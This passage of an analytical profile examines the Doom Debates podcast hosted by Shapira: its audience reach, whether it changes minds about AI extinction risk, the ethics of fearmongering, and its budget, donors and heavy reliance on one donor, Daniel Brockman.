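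In 2024, Shapira estimated that the *Dwarkesh Podcast*'s videos got 10 to 100 times as many views as his own. He later estimated that the show was 25 times ahead in watching and listening time. These are different measures, but they give no sign that he has been catching up.

### Has it changed anyone's mind?

Guests rarely change their P(doom) after talking to Shapira. By the summer of 2025 only one had raised his, by five percentage points, and Shapira called this his greatest victory. In March 2026 Noah Smith returned to explain why his own estimate had risen tenfold. Smith had leaned against Shapira's views on blockchains, so he doesn't agree easily. But a tenfold rise can mean going from 0.5% to 5%, and Shapira billed the episode as an explanation of an update Smith had already made. The rapid improvement in AI agents that winter may have done more to persuade Smith than the first interview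 did.

Shapira has changed his mind on at least one important point. He used to think mass unemployment would be uncomfortable but harmless, because everyone would live well on a basic income. A paper on "gradual disempowerment" and a conversation on the show with the computer scientist David Duvenaud persuaded him that people whose work is worth nothing also lose their power over institutions. He was less willing to give up a 2023 forecast that the US unemployment rate would rise by at least two percentage points by mid-2025. When it didn't, he admitted the mistake but extended the deadline by two years.

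It would be unfair to judge the show by whether it converts its guests, though, because Shapira told Trazzi that he wasn't trying to. Brodski, who was once religious, said that it took him months of arguing online to become an atheist and that no single conversation did it. Shapira hopes to shift undecided viewers a little with each episode. He also told Brodski that after a typical debate the guest's followers think the guest won and his own followers think he did. He finds this convenient because guests go home happy and offer to come back, but it also suggests that many viewers don't change their minds.

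A survey could settle this, but Shapira's later updates on Manifund and his written appeal of August 2026 don't include the surveys or the PauseAI counts he promised Trazzi. That is surprising, because a survey is cheap and he already polls his viewers. In 2024 he reported that 30% of those who answered one poll also listened to the podcast. He could ask new subscribers for their P(doom) and ask them again six months later. Around October 2026 a reader called Serhat proposed something similar for guests, in which each side would end a debate by naming the evidence that would change their mind and the show would return to the answers later. Shapira said he would try it with some guests.

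The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. Donors write that the show has taught them a lot, and one said that Shapira had inspired him to get more involved in AI safety advocacy. The fundraising page quotes praise from other hosts and writers, but Shapira chose the quotations. The podcast database Rephonic lists an average of 4.6 stars from 70 ratings, which also come mainly from people who like the show enough to rate it. A listener who gave it three stars in 2024 called the debates robust but wrote that Shapira "often gets derailed by side points". The podcast ranked 48th among technology shows in Canada on 30 December 2024 and 73rd the following April, according to MyPodcastData. In June 2026, Rephonic's page listed only one ranking, 201st in Finland.

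In February 2026, 80% of the show's YouTube audience was in the United States, Britain and Canada, where a change in public opinion could affect AI policy. But 96% of viewers were male. Shapira blamed this on the rationalist community, which has always been mostly men, and expected it to change as more popular guests came on. He told the fellows that the few women he could invite were also in demand elsewhere. When one of the fellows, Lauren, said that female guests would help, he agreed and asked for introductions to women who wanted to debate. Another fellow, who explains AI on her own channel, said that the audience for her latest video was entirely male, so the subject may be part of the reason. Shapira hopes the show will be seen as the voice of the public, which will be hard while it reaches so few women.

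His strongest evidence of influence concerns a much smaller group. Buterin and the head of a large technology company have liked his posts, and he thinks his most influential viewers are on Twitter. In 2026 he was one of six people recommending grants in the main track of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to give away $20 million to $40 million that year. His own figures also leave out the audiences he reaches on other people's shows, including Robert Wright's *Nonzero* and Steve Bannon's *War Room*. He therefore has some standing among people who already follow AI risk, but saying he has changed the general public's views would overstate the evidence.

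### If it works, will it make people miserable?

Brodski had seen some people fall into deep depression over AI, and he thought others would notice and refuse to learn about the subject at all. He would gladly tell everyone about it if they could have a P(doom) of 50% and still raise children and have barbecues with the neighbours, but he wasn't sure they could.

Shapira happily calls his work fearmongering. He compared fear to a fever, which is unpleasant but helps the body fight an infection, and he thinks a frightened public would demand strict regulation of AI companies. Brodski said he would prefer a low-grade fever that people could live with for years. Shapira then accused him of "recoil exaggeration", his own term for worrying more about the kick of a gun than about what the bullet will do. Shapira would rather have a fifth of the population struggle to cope with the news than have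 nobody care.

Steven Zuber, Brodski's co-host, pointed out that a gun is only useful to someone with a target, and most people can do very little about AI. Shapira later gave some of them a way to act when he released an episode in June 2026 urging people to vote for Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supports AI regulation. But the comparison with recoil still depends on whether frightening viewers leads to better policy, which Shapira hasn't measured.

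Shapira's better argument was that the first people to join any community that talks about doom will include many who were already drawn to despair, so the distress Brodski saw among rationalists overstates what would happen if the message reached everybody. This is plausible, and Brodski allowed that it might be the whole explanation. People went on with their lives during the Cold War while expecting a nuclear attack. But Shapira's audience in 2026 was still small and still resembled the community he was describing, so if he is right about who is most vulnerable, he was mostly talking to those people.

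## Donors, budget and staff

An audience this small brings in very little advertising money, but that hardly mattered in the first year because the show cost almost nothing to make. Shapira lived on his income from Relationship Hero and some savings, and paid contractors about $250 a month for clips and YouTube thumbnails. Most of the money spent on the show was his own, according to an update that Doom Debates posted on Manifund around mid-2025.

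That summer a viewer gave the show a Bitcoin. Shapira told the Frame fellows he decided that if a viewer would invest this much in him, he had to invest in himself. He immediately hired a full-time producer, Ori Nagel, and contracted professionals to build a studio. Nagel told the same audience on 2 February 2026 that he had been on the show for about six months, so he probably started around August 2025. Shapira began asking viewers for donations at about the same time.

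On a livestream in May 2026, Shapira named the donor as Daniel Brockman. The gift was slightly more than one Bitcoin, and the show got about $150,000 for it. Shapira had become known for attacking cryptocurrency companies, but he had always accepted that a blockchain was useful for money, so taking the gift didn't contradict his views.

### What the show costs

Nagel first heard Shapira talk about the danger of powerful AI almost twenty years ago. Nagel worked in public relations and advertising, then spent a year on communications for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. He puts his P(doom) at about 75%, so Shapira calls himself the optimist on the team. According to Shapira's August 2026 appeal, Nagel handles everything except hosting, including finding guests and outlining and editing episodes. A typical episode takes about twelve hours to edit.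 The two spend a couple of hours on the first minute because at least half the viewers leave during it.

Two interns, Alfred Churchill and Ronak Saxena, also help with production. The show pays its interns $25 an hour.

The studio cost $28,000. Shapira gave viewers a tour on 24 January 2026, according to the episode notes on Apple Podcasts. The studio has a fire burning behind the host and a figurine of the show's mascot, a dog pulling a lever. The dog is a play on the cartoon dog that sits in a burning room and says "This is fine".

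Production now costs $150,000 a year, of which $120,000 is Nagel's salary and $30,000 pays for interns and other outside help. If all of the $30,000 went to interns, it would pay for about 23 hours of work a week. Shapira spends any leftover money on marketing, and in 2026 the show sponsored LessOnline and Manifest, a conference about forecasting. Both are good places to meet donors, but most people at LessOnline have already heard of AI extinction risk.

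The budget includes no salary for Shapira, who took no income from the show in 2024 or 2025 and has promised to take none in 2026 or 2027. He says he would be open to a salary if he ever left his company to do the show full time.

The show earns about $5,000 a year from YouTube advertising and another $5,000 from paid subscriptions on Substack, the newsletter site that hosts the podcast. Together these cover about 7% of the $150,000 budget. A subscription costs $10 a month and unlocks no extra episodes, though Shapira will send subscribers a free T-shirt. As of September 2026, subscriptions brought in $4,700 a year, equivalent to 39 people paying for the whole year.

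Shapira told the Frame fellows that advertising could fund production if the show had 25 times as many views. The show was earning $400 a month from advertising then, so 25 times as much would be $120,000 a year, enough to pay Nagel but nobody else. By his estimate, that would take an audience roughly the size of the *Dwarkesh Podcast*'s. He described the growth needed as "a few doublings", but the show's YouTube viewing doesn't seem to have doubled since he hired Nagel.

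### Manifund and the Mission Partners

Donations have to pay for the rest. Doom Debates is legally Shapira trading under another name, and he can't offer donors a tax deduction himself. Manifund, a registered US charity, acts as the show's fiscal sponsor, which means it legally receives the gifts and passes the money on to the project. Shapira says in an episode's notes on Apple Podcasts that the arrangement took him about an hour to set up.

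Shapira raised a few thousand dollars from Manifund's own users, who look for projects to support on the site. Most of the money on his Manifund page came from viewers he had sent there himself. The total at the top of the page greatly understates what the show has raised, because it leaves out Brockman's gifts and a few other large ones made elsewhere.

The show, unusually, asks donors for at least $1,000. Those who give that much become Mission Partners and join a private chat channel, where they get some episodes early and learn who has agreed to debate. Shapira reasons that a small audience has to fund a show differently from a large one. If he had a million viewers and 10% of them gave $20, he would raise $2 million. But if he has a few thousand viewers and perhaps 1% would pay $10 a month, he would raise only a few hundred dollars a month. So he asks the few who can easily afford $1,000,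 such as software engineers and people who bought cryptocurrency early.

On the May livestream, Shapira called $1,000 a tiny amount, and a viewer, PunMasterSDP, objected. Shapira agreed that it isn't tiny for most people, and told anyone who would miss the money to enjoy the show and tell their friends about it. He also said that $1,000 or $5,000 might buy another month of production. At $150,000 a year, $1,000 pays for about two and a half days and $5,000 for about twelve.

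The results mostly support his approach. By September 2026, 52 people had given between $10 and $500 each, and their gifts made up less than a tenth of the money donated. One of them may be the donor who gave an amount equal to the price of a subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to "feel less guilty when the Day comes".

The $1,000 threshold may have cost him some steady income, though. Early in 2026 a viewer asked how to give $50 to $100 every month, which would be easier than one large payment. Shapira replied that he could take recurring payments only through the $10 subscription, but would look out for other ways. At $100 a month, the viewer would have qualified as a Mission Partner within a year.

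### How much depends on one donor

Shapira had 25 donors in February 2026, six months after he began asking. His August appeal lists 70, and the Manifund page, which he updated on 3 September, lists 78.

| Total given per donor | August 2026 (Shapira) | September 2026 (Doom Debates) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Other donors of $10,000 or more | $20,000 and $15,000 | $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000 |
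| $1,000 to $5,000 | 18 donors | 22 donors |
| $10 to $500 | 49 donors | 52 donors |

These counts are lower than the one he gave in May, when he said about 40 viewers had donated $1,000. Even by September, only 26 people had each given that much in total. He may have been counting gifts rather than donors, since some people have given several times.

Brockman, the largest donor, gave another $50,000. If everybody in the two lower bands gave the minimum, donations came to about $268,000 by September and Brockman's share was 75%. If they all gave the maximum, the total was $381,000 and his share was 52%. Either way, he has given more than everyone else combined. Shapira puts the total at "over $250k" and would presumably have written $300,000 if he had reached it, so Brockman's share is probably between 67% and 75%. In August it was between 50% and 74%. By September the show had gained donors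 but was no less dependent on Brockman.

By the same reasoning, the other donors together gave between about $68,000 and $100,000 in a little over a year. With advertising and subscriptions, that would cover roughly half to two thirds of the annual budget. Without Brockman, the show could still afford a part-time producer, but probably not a full-time one.

Brockman's second gift also came when the show badly needed money. Shapira had warned in May that production money might run out within a few months, and in August he needed another $50,000 to reach the end of the year. Brockman then gave that amount. On 3 September Shapira thanked him and reported about $50,000 in the bank, which suggests that the account would have been almost empty without the gift.

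### Foundations

A grant would make the show less dependent on Brockman. Shapira applied to the media programme of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He thought he had a good chance because he knew two of its founders, Max Tegmark, who had been a guest on the show, and Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype. They expressed some interest but had given nothing by February 2026.

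Shapira told the fellows that he was about to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn also funds it, so applying there would not have made Shapira much less reliant on the judgement of a few rich people.

By April, Shapira was one of the fund's dozen recommenders, each of whom was to direct about $3 million to $4 million of its money. Doom Debates could run for twenty years on $3 million. In May, he was asking viewers for $1,000 to keep it going for the next few months. In an episode that Play Podcasts dates to 11 April, he urged his audience to apply to the fund before the 22 April deadline and offered to check whether their project descriptions were clear. The episode notes don't mention him applying himself, which would have given him an obvious conflict of interest.

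Shapira doesn't seem to have received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its quicker, smaller grants could have reached applicants from early May, but on 3 September he wrote that all the show's funding to date had come from viewers, advertising and subscriptions. A larger grant could have come after that, since the fund expected to announce its main recommendations later in September and most of the money to arrive towards the end of the year. His Manifund page still had no news of one in early December.

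### Is the money unusually effective?

Shapira argues that the show fills a gap that no other project is directly trying to fill, and that money makes it grow faster. Better production and more persistent invitations bring in better-known guests, who bring in more viewers, and the larger audience attracts still better guests.

The show's history fits this argument poorly. Spending has risen from $250 to $12,500 a month, but Shapira still releases an episode about every four days, as he did before he had any staff. Most of the growth on YouTube came in the year when he worked almost alone. The money has paid for the studio and a producer who can pursue guests, and the guest list has improved a lot. Podcast downloads have grown too, but so far the better guests haven't brought the extra YouTube viewers that the argument depends on. Viewing might have fallen further without Nagel, and a year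 is a short time to judge him by.

Shapira also argues for giving now. On the May livestream he discussed a blog post about the huge sums that the AI boom is about to make available to charities. The OpenAI Foundation's share of OpenAI was worth about $220 billion at the time, and Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Shapira expects some of this money to reach the show, partly because it has fans who became very rich by investing in Anthropic. Until then he needs donations as a "bridge". He told viewers that someone who gave $1,000 that day could take credit for the million dollars that somebody else might donate in six months, because the small gift would have kept the show alive.

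This would be a strong argument if the show were going to close. But when a donor asked in September what would happen if the fundraising failed, Shapira answered that "the show must go on". In the worst case, he said, he would produce fewer episodes by himself, at lower quality and with fewer prominent guests. A $1,000 donation would therefore help keep the show at its present standard for a little longer. That could still make the million somewhat more likely, but the credit would have to be shared among everyone who gave in the meantime. The six months ended in late November with no sign of the million on the Manifund page.

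The money Shapira is hoping for would bring a difficulty, because a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares would have a financial interest in one of the show's main targets. Earlier in the same livestream, he had criticised Anthropic for hiring the researcher Andrej Karpathy to work on AI that improves itself, and had called the company the best of the worst. He seems relaxed about donors having such a stake, and described it as a "delicious irony" that Tallinn, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, was spending some of his wealth from the company on reducing existential risk.

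Shapira's promise to carry on alone is credible because he has already done so for a year. Nagel has more to lose from an unreliable income, and in September Shapira said he was raising more money to give the team job security. The $50,000 then in the bank was enough for four months, to the end of December 2026, and another year at the same level would cost $150,000. Donations were still coming in during November, including one from a Canadian who would have given more if card fees had not taken 4% to 6%. In early December the Manifund page still showed the September balance, and Shapira had not announced that he had the money for 2027.
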